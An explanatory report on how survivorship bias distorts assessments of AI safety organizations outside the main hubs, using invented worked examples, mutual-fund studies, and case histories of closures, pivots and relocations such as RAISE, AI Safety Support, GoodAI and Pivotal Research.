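# Survivorship bias in judging the track record of AI safety organizations outside the main hubs

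## Non-hub AI safety organizations and survivorship bias

AI safety organizations try to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some do technical research, for example on how to test a model for dangerous abilities or keep it under human control. Others write policy proposals and advise legislators. Many of the smaller ones train newcomers through courses and fellowships, or run meetings and shared offices where people interested in the field find each other. Insiders call this work field-building or community building.

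Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about all cases after studying only those that passed a selection, such as staying open. It is likely to affect assessments of AI safety groups far from the field's main centres, because many are small and young, and a small group that stops can leave very little for a later assessor to find.

### Where the organizations are, and the claim at stake

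*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, places most of the field's talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, with Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge some way behind. In this report, the three hubs are the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington, and London together with Oxford and Cambridge. Many local groups also call themselves an "AI safety hub", including ones in Singapore and Lisbon, but neither city is a hub in this sense.

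A non-hub organization is an AI safety group founded outside the hubs. It keeps that label even if it later moves. Otherwise, all the achievements of a group that started in Warsaw and then took an office in London would count as London's.

AI safety organizations are unevenly spread outside the hubs. In August 2026 CalEA, the founder of the Lisbon group, went through an online map of AI safety communities for a proposal called *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*. The map showed seven communities in all of Africa, fewer than in the Netherlands, and only three of the seven had a website. It showed two in the Arabic-speaking world and none in South Korea or in seven EU member states. According to *Dorms for AI Safety*, China has several organizations, including Concordia and Beijing-AISI, but nobody seems to move there for the work as people move to Berkeley. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos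 Globales (ORCG), a policy group for Spain and Latin America, finds a similar pattern for work on global catastrophes in general, with most organizations in the English-speaking world and a smaller share in central and northern Europe.

The claim in question is that new AI safety groups outside the hubs produce useful research, policy influence or trained people often enough to justify their cost. ENAIS, a European network of such groups, takes a mild version of this view. Its post *Start an AIS safety field-building organization at the city* says founding city and national groups "can be a valuable way to contribute to AI Safety".

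The case for the claim rests mostly on plausible mechanisms. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that mid-career professionals with settled lives will not move to California, that would-be founders face the same obstacle, and that a field packed into a few cities drifts into groupthink. It also gives reasons for doubt. People able to set up a good local centre have other valuable things to do. A shared office needs a community to fill it, but the community has trouble growing without the office. Concentration may also have benefits that dispersal would destroy. Reasoning alone will not settle which considerations matter more. A count of past attempts would help a great deal if it included the failures.

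### Survivorship bias and its neighbours

The classic example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald, working for the US military in a research group at Columbia University, studied damage on aircraft that had returned from combat. In the usual telling, officers wanted to add armour where the returning planes had the most bullet holes, but Wald argued that it should go where they had few or no holes. The planes with holes in the most commonly damaged places had still made it home. Enemy fire had presumably struck the engines as well, and if few returning planes had damaged engines, that was because a hit there brought a plane down.

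Wald knew how many planes were missing, even though he could not inspect them, because the air force knew how many had taken off. Assessors of AI safety groups outside the hubs lack this advantage because it is uncertain how many groups were started.

Survivorship bias is easy to confuse with two other problems, and all three appear in one sentence from a related field. The European AI & Society Fund pays civil society groups to work on the social effects of AI, which overlaps with AI safety. A key finding in its *Impact report* reads: "Grantees have all achieved significant increase in capacity thanks to the funding".

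The report covers organizations that won grants in the fund's first open call and began work in 2021, and it draws on what they reported in April 2023. A grantee that had collapsed by then might have had nobody left to write a report. The word "all" would then refer only to the grantees that still existed, which would be survivorship bias.

The "significant increase" may be biased because the grantees judged their own progress and reported it to their funder. They may have been scrupulous, but they had an incentive to overstate their progress, and would have had it even if every grantee had survived and replied.

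"Thanks to the funding" is a claim about what would have happened without it. According to the fuller version of the report, the European AI & Society Fund's *Insights from grantees* (2023), increased capacity allowed the group AlgorithmWatch to help coordinate civil society's input on the Council of Europe's AI convention. An outsider could confirm that AlgorithmWatch did this, but it is much harder to find out whether it would have done so without the grant, or whether another group would have stepped in.

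Each problem needs its own remedy. A complete list of grantees would include the groups that closed, and an audit of the surviving groups' claims would check for exaggeration. Even with a complete and honest record, evaluators would still need to estimate what would have happened without these groups.

### The terms of a fair count

Here, a track record is what a set of organizations achieved, counted over all those that were started. In ordinary speech the phrase often means a list of accomplishments, but nobody can compute a rate from such a list.

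To count everything that was started, an assessor needs a cohort, which is all the organizations or projects that started or were funded in a stated period. The winners of the European fund's first open call are a well-defined cohort because the fund chose them before anyone knew how they would do. The sampling frame is the list from which an assessor draws cases to study. It could be a list of grants made in 2021 or a map of communities active today, but the map is much riskier for this purpose because a group that closed last year may no longer be on it.

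Visibility is the probability that an organization with a given outcome appears in the evidence an assessor uses. The bias depends on how visibility differs between outcomes. If successes and failures were equally visible, an assessor could miss half of both and still get the success rate roughly right. When failures are harder to see, the assessor will overestimate it. Geography and language may add to the difference in visibility. For example, CalEA knew of an AI safety community in Jakarta that existed only as a WhatsApp group, so few people outside Indonesia would notice if its members stopped posting.

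Organizations also end, or half-end, in different ways:

- Closure is the end of an organization's operations, with or without a public notice.
- A pivot is a change of main activity, here one that takes an organization away from AI safety unless the text states otherwise.
- Dormancy is the state of a group that still exists in name but has no paid staff or recent output.

Many groups have not reached any of these states yet. *Scaling AI Safety in Europe*, a strategy for linking local groups, dates most major AI safety organizations to about 2020 or later, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* identifies 2024 as a record year for new organizations. If a two-year-old group is still open, an assessor knows only that it has lasted at least two years. Statisticians call this kind of incomplete follow-up "censoring". It would be a mistake to count such a group as a permanent success or to drop it from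 the sample.

The assessor has to define "success" before choosing any cases. Otherwise, the assessor tends to fit the definition to the cases, crediting one group for its papers and another, which has none, for its lively events. In the extreme case, success means "still running" and the sample includes only running groups, so the success rate is 100 percent regardless of how many groups closed or what the surviving ones achieved.

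*AI Safety Hub Free Agency* sets targets for its own project that someone could check in 2028. CalEA proposes to send experienced founders to cities without an AI safety group for three to six months, where each would set up an organization with a local owner and then mentor it from abroad. The targets are at least four new groups in a year, fellowships with at least ten graduates, events that at least ten people regularly attend, and at least five people from each city accepted into further fellowships or AI safety jobs. CalEA also gives a tolerable failure rate, writing that the venture would be worthwhile "even if only half survive".

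### What a group's own annual reviews can show

Evidence about non-hub groups seldom comes in that form and more often comes from the groups themselves. ORCG's annual reviews are a good example because they are detailed and most of their claims can be checked.

ORCG began in February 2023 and works on AI, pandemics and food supply after a catastrophe that blocks sunlight, such as a nuclear war. *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023) lists its output from the first nine months: four reports, four academic articles (three of them accepted by journals), three policy papers and several collaborations. The AI work included a report on managing AI risk in Spain and a position paper for the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. An Argentine government commission included ORCG's chapter on extreme food catastrophes in its working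 manual.

The review of 2024 follows the same pattern. ORCG helped draw up the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, secured funding from Open Philanthropy for a project called the AI Risk Explorer, and published a report on using European supercomputers for AI research. Outsiders can look up most of these outputs, although one of the 2023 papers and the Argentine chapter are not public. This is a respectable amount of work for a group that was less than two years old.

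Neither review lists proposals that officials ignored or projects that the team gave up. Such omissions are normal in annual reviews and are a result of self-reporting. Survivorship bias is a separate problem, which arises because a group can publish an annual review only while it operates. ORCG posted its 2023 review in mid-December. A similar group that ran out of money that October would have had no staff to write one. A collection of annual reviews will therefore usually lack the last and worst year of every group that closed, and will omit short-lived groups entirely.

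Surviving groups sometimes publish bad news, particularly when they need money. In November 2024, JorgeTorresC, JuanGarcia and Bas warned in *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind* that without donations most of the projects they planned outside AI would probably not go ahead. In its 2024 review, ORCG repeated the concern and reported that its AI work had funding through 2025. It later appealed urgently for at least $55,000 within a month to keep its other programmes running. Had those programmes ended, someone assessing AI safety groups would still have counted ORCG as a survivor, even though someone assessing work on food security would have recorded a loss.

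These appeals also use "track record" in its everyday sense. In the November fundraiser, ORCG wrote "Our track record speaks for itself" and pointed to a list of publications. In the emergency appeal, it claimed a "proven track record" and referred readers to the two annual reviews. This is a reasonable way to describe one organization's output, but it doesn't show how many groups like ORCG were started in Spain, Latin America or anywhere else, or what became of them.

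A search in 2026 found no ORCG review for 2025. The group may have stopped writing reviews or published one that the search missed, so this result is not evidence that the group closed. An assessor who counted it as a failure would be guessing.

### Published assessments of non-hub groups

The closest thing to a general assessment is a passage in *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, where CalEA writes that "There is already a proven model of success" and gives two examples. The founder of the Singapore AI Safety Hub came from abroad and found a local partner. CalEA, also an outsider, started the Lisbon group with local help and reports that many people then wanted to get involved. CalEA argues that other cities could copy this model.

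CalEA gives no rule for choosing these two cases. Both groups exist, and CalEA founded one of them. CalEA does not say how many other outsiders tried the same thing and gave up. It mentions a community in Japan that has not become a "continuous and meaningful hub", but does not explain how that community began, so it is hard to tell whether Japan counts against the model. The Lisbon group was still preparing its first fellowship, so it had not yet met the proposal's standard of ten graduates. The two cases show that a foreigner can start an AI safety group in a new city, but they provide almost no evidence of how often such a group lasts or does useful work, which a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for four more.

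ORCG drew a broader conclusion from a single case. In its theory of change, a Spanish-language document explaining how its work should lead to results, ORCG reasoned that if it had found so many opportunities in only nine months, many more probably remained, and that the same was true practically worldwide. This inference is less fragile than it looks because it concerns opportunities, not results. A good opening in Argentine disaster planning does not disappear because a group in another country failed. Still, a team that had searched another region for nine months and found nothing would have had little reason to publish a theory of change.

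Web searches in 2026 found no assessment that chose European or Asian AI safety groups by a stated rule and generalized from them, and no study that measures survivorship bias among non-hub AI safety organizations. The search for such assessments consisted of only three queries, none devoted to Asia alone and none run on preprint archives, so one may well exist. Until someone measures the bias in these organizations, estimates of its possible size have to draw on fields where researchers have measured it, such as finance and the study of unpublished research.

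## How missing failures change an estimated success rate

The size of the error from missing failures, and occasionally its direction, depends on how visible successes and failures each are.

### The observed success rate

Suppose founders started N groups in some period and a share p of them succeeded, by a definition that the assessor chose beforehand. That makes pN successes and (1 − p)N failures. Let v1 be the visibility of a success and v0 the visibility of a failure. The assessor can expect to find pN·v1 successes and (1 − p)N·v0 failures. The observed success rate is the number of successes found divided by the number of groups found. N appears in every term and cancels out:

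observed rate = p·v1 / (p·v1 + (1 − p)·v0)

If v1 and v0 are equal, they cancel and the observed rate is p. If v0 is zero, the observed rate is 100 percent however small p is.

Suppose that 10 of 40 groups outside the main hubs succeeded and 30 failed, a true success rate of 25 percent. An assessor who has a 90 percent chance of finding each success and a 40 percent chance of finding each failure would find about 9 successes and 12 failures, and would estimate a success rate of 43 percent (9 out of 21). The estimate is too high because the assessor missed about 18 failures and only one success.

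The same calculation is simpler in odds. The true odds of success are 1 to 3. Successes are 2.25 times as visible as failures (0.9 divided by 0.4), so the observed odds are 2.25 to 3, which is again 43 percent. Only the ratio of the two visibilities affects the estimate, so halving both would halve the number of groups the assessor finds but leave the estimate at 43 percent. A bigger sample from the same sources wouldn't help either. With 400 groups, the assessor would find about 90 successes among 210 visible groups, which is still 43 percent, and would probably be more confident in that estimate.

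The error is proportionally largest where success is rare. With the same visibilities, a true rate of 5 percent would look like 10.6 percent, more than double, while a true rate of 75 percent would look like 87 percent, which might not change anyone's decision.

People seem to underestimate how often failure occurs in many parts of life. *The Failure Gap* (2026), a commentary on a 2025 paper of the same name, reports that failure occurs about 61 percent of the time across more than 30 domains, including restaurants, college degrees and painkillers, while people estimate about 41 percent on average. If visibility alone explained this gap, successes would have to be about 2.25 times as visible as failures. The invented example uses the same ratio by coincidence, so the match does not support the example. Optimism could also produce the gap, and findings about domains such as painkillers are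 weak evidence about nonprofits.

### Comparing hub and non-hub groups

Now suppose that 40 hub groups also have a true success rate of 25 percent and equally visible successes, but an assessor has an 80 percent chance of hearing about each failure, perhaps because more people in the field knew the founders. The assessor finds 9 successes and 24 failures, an observed success rate of 27 percent. Non-hub groups appear to succeed far more often, at 43 percent, although the two sets performed equally well.

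A difference in visibility can also hide a real difference in performance. If 40 percent of the hub groups had succeeded, the assessor would have found about 14 successes and 19 failures, again a success rate of about 43 percent. The two observed rates would be the same, even though the hub groups' true success rate was 15 percentage points higher.

Missing cases can also make the estimated success rate too low. Some successes are hard to see from outside, such as confidential advice to a ministry or a student who later does good work under another organization's name. Suppose there are 10 non-hub successes and 30 failures, and an assessor has a 30 percent chance of finding each success and a 40 percent chance of finding each failure. On average, the assessor would find 3 successes and 12 failures, which gives a success rate of 20 percent instead of the true 25 percent. An assessor who assumed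 that survivorship bias always inflates the success rate would lower this estimate, moving it further from the true rate.

| Invented case (40 groups, true rate 25%) | v1 | v0 | Successes found | Failures found | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hub, failures hard to see | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9 | 12 | 43% |
| Hub | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 | 24 | 27% |
| Non-hub, successes harder to see than failures | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 | 12 | 20% |

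Failures are probably harder to find than successes, since a group normally has some reason to publicize a success. But this is a guess, and it could be wrong for groups that work quietly with governments or in languages the assessor does not read.

Missing failures affect the estimated success rate across groups. ORCG's reports and articles exist whether or not a dozen similar groups vanished, so it would make no sense to mark down a particular group by an average amount for survivorship.

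### Measurements from mutual funds

The bias has been measured in mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it. When a fund does badly, its managers may close it or merge it into another. According to McDonald (2004), *Mutual-Fund Math Puts A Sheen on Returns*, the databases that fund companies and the media generally used at the time then dropped the dead fund's entire history of returns. Among the surviving funds that invested in large companies, 60 percent had beaten the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Including the dead funds lowered the share to under half.

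That is the closest match to the formula, because it concerns a success rate. Academic studies have mostly measured the effect on average returns. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, took funds that existed at the end of 1976 and followed them until 1993, whether or not they survived. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to calculate what its investors had received, so that its record did not end prematurely. A draft of *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) reports that their study found survivorship inflated measured annual performance by between zero and two percentage points, depending on the model used to judge performance.

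The published version of that draft, by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), covers 2,071 American funds that invested in a broad range of shares between 1962 and 1995. By the end, 725 had disappeared. On average, 3.6 percent of funds vanished each year, more through mergers than liquidation, and the vanished funds had trailed the survivors by about 4 percent a year. To measure the bias, the researchers took every possible sample of a given length from those 34 years and calculated the average return once with all funds and once with only the funds still operating at the end of the sample.

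| Length of sample | Average overstatement of annual return |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.07 percentage points |
| 5 years | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 0.66 |
| 15 years | 0.85 |
| 30 years | 1.04 |

The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several bad years rather than one. If a fund has just had the first of three bad years, a researcher who compiles a one-year sample at that moment will include it because it is still open. A researcher who compiles a long sample three years later will leave the fund out, along with all its bad years. Carhart and colleagues prove with a simple model that the bias would be the same at every length if funds closed because of a single year's return.

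Their own database is missing all returns for 53 of the vanished funds, often because the funds were too small to appear in any published source. Since these funds had probably done badly, the researchers warn that their comparison is likely to understate the bias. This matters for anyone planning to assemble a complete list of small AI safety groups, because some of the smallest failures were still missing after a great deal of work on an industry that publishes its results.

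Newer data give a figure of the same order. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, published by Dimensional, a company that sells funds, compares the alpha of actively managed American share funds from 1991 to 2020. Alpha is the part of a fund's return that its exposure to general market risks does not explain. The median alpha was −0.84 percent a year among surviving funds and −1.44 percent among all funds, a difference of 0.60 percentage points.

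Survivorship can also make past success appear to predict future success when it does not. Brown, Goetzmann, Ibbotson and Ross (1992) showed this for investment funds in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, using theory and numerical examples rather than estimating how much survivorship inflates average returns. If managers are equally skilled but some take much bigger risks, the riskier funds tend to finish near the top or the bottom, and those at the bottom close. A riskier fund still in the sample after two years has probably done well, and is likely to have done so in both years. Strong performance then looks like a lasting trait of certain funds. In their examples, the effect was strong enough to account for the evidence of predictability that other researchers had reported.

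Among the real funds that Carhart and colleagues studied, however, past performance predicted later performance less well for survivors than for all funds. When funds close after several bad years, the sample loses its repeat losers, whose results were the most consistent of all. The remaining sample has too many funds that had one good spell and one bad one. Leaving out closed funds can therefore create a false pattern of consistency or hide a true one, and telling which has happened requires some knowledge of why the funds closed.

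### Why the size does not carry over to nonprofits

The finance figure of one percentage point a year can't be used to correct the success rate of AI safety organizations. It is a difference in annual return, and a group that trains researchers or advises a parliament has no annual return. A one-point error in returns also doesn't correspond to any particular error in a success rate. In the figures that McDonald reported, survivorship was enough to make a minority of winners look like a majority.

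The size of survivorship bias varies widely even within finance, partly with how many funds close. Allen, Cliff and Meerschaert (2018), in *Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard*, studied hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds mainly for wealthy investors and institutions. Of the 4,066 hedge funds in their data at the start, only 882 had a complete record ten years later. The median annual return was 5.7 percent among those 882 funds, but 3.8 percent when the researchers included the other funds' partial records and assumed that investors had moved their money into another available fund. Across different kinds of investment products, the correction grew with the closure rate. Estimates also differ for the same kind of fund, partly because researchers use different databases. Liang, in *Hedge Funds: The Living and the Dead*, found published estimates for hedge funds ranging from 0.16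 to 3 percent a year.

The reason for closing also affects the size of the bias. Rohleder, Scholz and Wilkens (2011), in *Bond fund disappearance*, examined American bond funds from 1993 to 2009 and found that returns had very little to do with which ones disappeared. The funds that closed tended to be small or to have investors withdrawing money. The bias in returns was therefore smaller than for share funds, but it still overstated average performance by up to 40 percent because the average was so close to zero.

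Nonprofits may resemble the bond funds more than the share funds. A local AI safety group can close despite doing good work because its founder takes a job abroad or its only funder changes priorities. A group can also stay open for years on a patient donor's money and achieve little. The weaker the link between results and closure, the less leaving out closed groups distorts the estimated success rate. If there were no link, the surviving groups would be a fair sample of all groups' results, though they would still give a false idea of how long groups last.

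The finance studies do not provide a figure for non-hub groups, but they are good evidence that the bias is real where poor results lead to closure, and that researchers can measure it by starting from an old list and following everyone on it. The finance researchers had a great advantage because most closed funds had left monthly figures behind, whereas a closed AI safety group may have left only a website or nothing at all.

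### Why risky practices look good among survivors

Missing failures also mislead new founders, who mostly want to know what to copy. The organization theorist Jerker Denrell showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that a risky practice can appear to improve performance even if it makes no difference on average. This can happen because people learn about management by watching organizations that still exist, and books and the business press steer them further towards the successful ones.

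In a hypothetical example, 20 AI safety groups divide their effort among courses, events and research, and each scores 5 on a ten-point scale of results. Another 20 groups each focus on a single project. Half of them succeed and score 9, while the other half fail and score 1, so both approaches average 5. If every group that scored below 3 then closes, an observer who visits the remaining 30 will find 20 diversified groups at 5 and 10 focused groups at 9. The observer could reasonably but wrongly conclude that focusing gives better results on average, because the ten focused groups that failed are missing from the sample.

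Denrell expected practices such as concentrating resources and acting on unreliable or uninformed methods to look better than they are. Both produce more extreme results. This does not imply that such practices are bad. Concentrating resources may help a small group, but surviving groups would look much the same whether it helped or not.

This error can affect the lessons people draw from non-hub groups. CalEA's model, in which a foreign founder arrives in a new city and finds a local partner, is a fairly risky way to start an organization because it depends on one person's contacts in a place they barely know. If it sometimes works very well but often collapses within months, people will hear about the successes in Singapore and Lisbon but not about the collapses. The error can also affect judgments about which personal qualities help founders succeed. A Stanford GSB (2004) article on Denrell's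 work points out that failing on a large scale also takes persistence and a talent for persuading sceptics. A founder who gives up early, or cannot persuade anyone to fund a doubtful plan, does not get far enough to lose much money. Successful founders would show plenty of persistence in interviews, but founders whose groups closed might show just as much.

Denrell's effect depends on poor performers disappearing or dropping out of sight. If struggling AI safety groups survive for years on small grants, an observer will meet some of the focused groups whose projects failed, and the illusion will be weaker. Adding failures to the sample also doesn't fully correct the problem. According to Stanford GSB, Denrell thought people deceive themselves about success even when they know as much about failed organizations as about successful ones.

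### The hits-based objection

A funder might answer that success rates are beside the point. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Hits-Based Giving* sets out this view for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving tries to maximize expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. By that standard, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as a $1 million grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. A funder who makes many grants of the second kind expects most of them to fail. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough.

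The view has some historical support. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research led to the Green Revolution, and Coefficient Giving cites an estimate that this saved roughly a billion people from starvation. One such success could outweigh a very large number of failures. If one non-hub group prevented a disaster, the unnoticed closure of thirty others would seem minor by comparison.

The objection is right about total benefit, since leaving out a group that achieved nothing doesn't change the sum. But this assumes that failed groups did no harm. Coefficient Giving itself notes that a poorly executed advocacy campaign might set back a policy goal, and omitting such a failure would make the total look too high. It also assumes that the assessor has found the hits. When most of the value comes from one or two groups, overlooking one of them would distort the estimate far more than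 overlooking twenty failures.

Missing failures also make each success look less expensive, because the failed groups spent money too. Suppose each of the 40 invented non-hub groups cost $200,000. The total is $8 million for 10 successes, or $800,000 each. An assessor who sees only 9 successes and 12 failures will count $4.2 million, or about $467,000 per success. The gap narrows if failed groups shut early and spend less. At $100,000 per failure, the true cost per success is $500,000 and the apparent cost is about $333,000. An outsider who adds up the budgets of visible groups would make this mistake, but a funder with complete accounts would not make it about its own grants.

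Missing failures also change the estimated odds for the next group, and hits-based reasoning depends on those odds more than most reasoning does. In Coefficient Giving's example, the risky grant matches the safe one only because its chance of success is 10 percent. If the real chance were 5 percent, it would prevent 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe grant. If successes and failures were as visible as in the first invented example, a true rate of 5 percent would look like 10.6 percent, and a funder who relied on the visible record would choose the worse grant.

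The same difficulty affects someone who funds only a few attempts, as CalEA's proposal for at least four new groups would require. If each group had an independent 25 percent chance of success, all four would fail about 32 percent of the time. At the inflated success rate of 43 percent, all four would fail about 11 percent of the time. A small donor who pays for four groups has more reason to ask about the odds beforehand than a large foundation, whose results can average out over hundreds of grants.

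Missing failures can also mislead people about which bets are promising. Coefficient Giving reports that, in the case studies it read and commissioned, philanthropic hits often came from unconventional ideas. On Denrell's argument, we would expect this even if unconventional ideas did no better than others on average, because they would still supply more of the extreme successes. To find out whether unconventional grants are a good bet, someone would have to look at the ones that failed as well. Coefficient Giving also favours people with strong track records because it thinks past performance predicts future results. That may well be true, but the mutual-fund studies show that a sample of survivors can easily distort this kind of evidence in either direction.

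To its credit, Coefficient Giving discloses its misses. It says its work on gene drives, a genetic technique for combating malaria, has not yet saved lives, and that most of the US pandemic-preparedness funding it supported was never authorized. Its staff also forecast the odds that grants will succeed and track those forecasts over time, which requires recording failures. A full count of hits and misses would show whether the hits come often enough. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to get it done.

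## Closures, pivots and relocations among non-hub groups

The formula for the observed success rate counts every group as either a success or a failure, but real groups can be hard to classify. A group can close, switch to video games, or move to London under a new name. In each case, it disappears from its home country's list of AI safety groups. An assessor who treats these exits alike will get the success rate wrong and may make non-hub groups look worse than they are.

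### Two closures with different causes

RAISE was a project to build an online course for people who wanted to do AI safety research. A bachelor's student in the Netherlands started it with no dedicated co-founder, no contacts among funders and 10 to 15 hours a week to spare. The founder's *RAISE post-mortem* describes about two years of work, which ended in June 2019.

More than 80 people volunteered to write material, but most did not turn up consistently, so RAISE gradually switched to paying contributors. Its funding covered about one full-time job at a low wage. It never had more than two months' money in hand, and the founder spent nearly all the time available on overhead. About a year in, the project moved to the EA Hotel in Blackpool, in northern England. The hotel gave cheap or free lodging to people working on projects linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find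 the most useful ways of doing good. RAISE grew there to about four full-time workers and fairly soon had a basic version of the course.

A major AI safety research organization then ended its experimental support for RAISE, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, rejected an application. When the founder asked what version of RAISE they would fund, the funders said roughly that they agreed with the vision, but that the core product wasn't coming together well enough to justify more work. By then the founder was out of money, tired and less convinced that the course mattered, and decided to quit.

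RAISE clearly closed, but an assessor could easily leave it out of the sample. The founder had first meant it to be a small project, "not a full-blown charity", so a study that included only registered organizations might miss it. Such a rule would probably exclude many early failures, since founders have less reason to register a project that is going badly. RAISE also ended in England, so an assessor who classified groups by their last address would count it as a British failure rather than a Dutch one.

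AI Safety Support, an Australian group, is harder to classify. It offered newcomers a newsletter, free coaching and an online discussion space, and it managed grants for projects that had no legal body of their own (fiscal sponsorship). Its leader announced an indefinite pause, and called it a pause because somebody might reopen the group one day. The Australian charity behind it continued to support several other projects. The donation site Every.org has a page for AI Safety Support that lists Ashgro, the leader's next organization, as its host.

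An assessor could therefore defend three codes: closed for the group's own programme, open for the charity, and dormant for the name. Closed is the best code for someone who wants to know what became of the services, but the assessor must first choose which of the three to track, and track the same one for every group.

The reasons for the two closures also differ. Funders refused RAISE because they doubted its product. AI Safety Support ran out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. A private donor who could have funded it for a year held back, assuming that the fund's silence meant it had concerns. A few days after announcing the pause, AI Safety Support's leader learned that the fund had not decided because it was short of money itself, and inferred that it would already have rejected the application if it had fallen below the fund's usual standard.

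AI Safety Support closed partly because its funder had run out of money and partly because its leader was burnt out and would not have wanted to run the group through another round of fundraising. These reasons have little to do with whether the coaching helped anyone, so the closure is almost no evidence about the quality of the group's work, much like that of the bond funds that disappeared for reasons unrelated to their returns. RAISE's closure does provide some evidence about the quality of its work.

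### GoodAI's pivot and its dormant institute

The game developer Marek Rosa founded GoodAI in Prague in 2014 with $10 million of his own money. In December 2016 the company launched an institute to compare different groups' plans for reaching general AI and for keeping people safe once it exists. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* describes the institute's aim as "accelerating the search for safe human-level artificial intelligence". In May 2017 the institute held a workshop at GoodAI's offices on how to stop developers from neglecting safety in a race to build general AI. That November, Rosa's *AI Race Avoidance* (2017) set out plans for a public competition on the same problem.

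GoodAI's own timeline lists the launch of the competition in January 2018 under "AI ethics & safety", and no later entry is about safety. The next research entry, from December 2019, is about Badger, a design for AI systems that learn continually. Entries from 2022 cover AI in games and agents built from language models. GoodAI therefore probably pivoted away from safety in 2018 or 2019, although a timeline of highlights could omit smaller safety projects.

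GoodAI began working on drones long after its shift away from AI safety. It was posting about a drone dock by June 2025. GoodAI's *Prometheus* (2025) announced a separate venture to sell autonomous drone swarms for search and rescue, industrial inspection and defence, and in June 2026 GoodAI was looking for partners to test a second prototype. An assessor who noticed the shift only when the drones appeared would date it about six years too late, and would wrongly count GoodAI as a surviving AI safety organization for all of those years.

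GoodAI's place in the sample is also debatable, because its founding goal was to build general AI and safety was one of several activities. The assessor should decide whether to include it based on what the company was doing in 2017. Excluding it because its website now shows drones would be choosing the sample by outcome, and an assessor who did that consistently would never find a pivot.

The AI Roadmap Institute is the clearest AI safety case of dormancy found so far. The latest event that GoodAI lists for it is the workshop of May 2017, though the list may be incomplete, since Rosa mentioned plans for another workshop in Tokyo that autumn. GoodAI now refers to founding the institute as something it did in the past. There seems to have been no closure notice, and the institute's page is still online, so anyone counting working web pages would record it as a survivor.

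### Moving to London

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) ran summer research fellowships on global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. In 2024 it became Pivotal Research and held its fourth fellowship in London. *Announcing the Pivotal Research Fellowship* explains that the old name no longer fitted because the organization's work had spread beyond Switzerland. The team told a reader that only the fellowship had moved, not the whole organization.

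Their main reason was that Switzerland had a comparatively small network of people working on catastrophic risk. Experience had also convinced them that fellowships alone are a poor way to build a new hub, because they are seasonal and do little to keep people in a place for long. The team's experience is useful evidence on whether non-hub groups can flourish where they start. They still saw value in spreading the field out and were considering later projects away from the hubs.

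The programme has done well by the usual outward signs. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $286,500 for the Swiss fellowship. A later grant was worth £663,000 (about $837,000), according to Open Philanthropy's *Pivotal Research Research Fellowships*. The seventh cohort met in London from February to April 2026, according to Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*. In a LessWrong announcement, tobias h says the next fellowship will start on 18 January and last 15 weeks. In another post, he reports that about 70 percent of recent fellows went on to funded extensions. That figure comes from the programme itself, and some fellows work on biological risks instead of AI.

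An assessor searching for CHERI today could easily conclude that it had closed and count a success as a failure. Counting Pivotal as a London group would be worse, because it would also credit the hubs with that success. If groups that do well are more likely to afford a move, losing track of them will understate the non-hub success rate.

Even if Pivotal keeps its non-hub label, which of its results a funder should count depends on the decision. A funder deciding whether to back a founder in Zurich should count them all, because backing that founder might lead to something similar. If the decision is whether a programme should stay in Zurich, the funder should give most weight to the three fellowships before 2024, because the later cohorts had London's mentors and offices nearby. Recording each group's location by year would help with both decisions.

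Hubs can also draw away part of a group's work. AI Safety Tokyo helped run the Technical AI Safety conference in Tokyo in 2024 and 2025, but the 2026 conference took place in Oxford. Koskinen, in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, writes that the move "cuts both ways", because the conference was good enough for its co-organizer, Noeon Research, to pitch it in Oxford, but Tokyo lacked the money to keep it. Koskinen is a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo and was appealing for donations, so he had a reason to stress money. A record that tracked only organizations would show no change, because AI Safety Tokyo still exists.

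The PIBBSS fellowship, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, also moved to London in 2024. According to *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024*, it moved into the same shared office as Pivotal's fellowship and gave its fellows more contact with the wider field.

### A transfer in Brussels

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank on emerging technology, spent about two years building a team on advanced AI. In 2026 its board decided to turn the team's current work into an independent foundation called Arq, led by Max Reddel. In *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, the centre says it made this decision because the field moves fast enough to need its own institution. Arq will continue the work with its own finances, and the centre will keep working on a range of technologies, including AI.

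The centre describes this as a promotion. It says that official EU strategies cited its research and that it regularly briefed senior policymakers in private. Outsiders can check the citations but not the briefings.

An assessor could undercount or overcount the work in this case. Someone who saw the AI team disappear from the centre's website might record a closure or a pivot and leave out Arq as too new to judge, so a productive programme would count as a failure. Someone working from a list of active organizations might instead count the centre and Arq as two successes, crediting both with the same two years of work. Assessors can avoid both errors by following the programme across the split and counting it once, with Arq's own record starting after the split.

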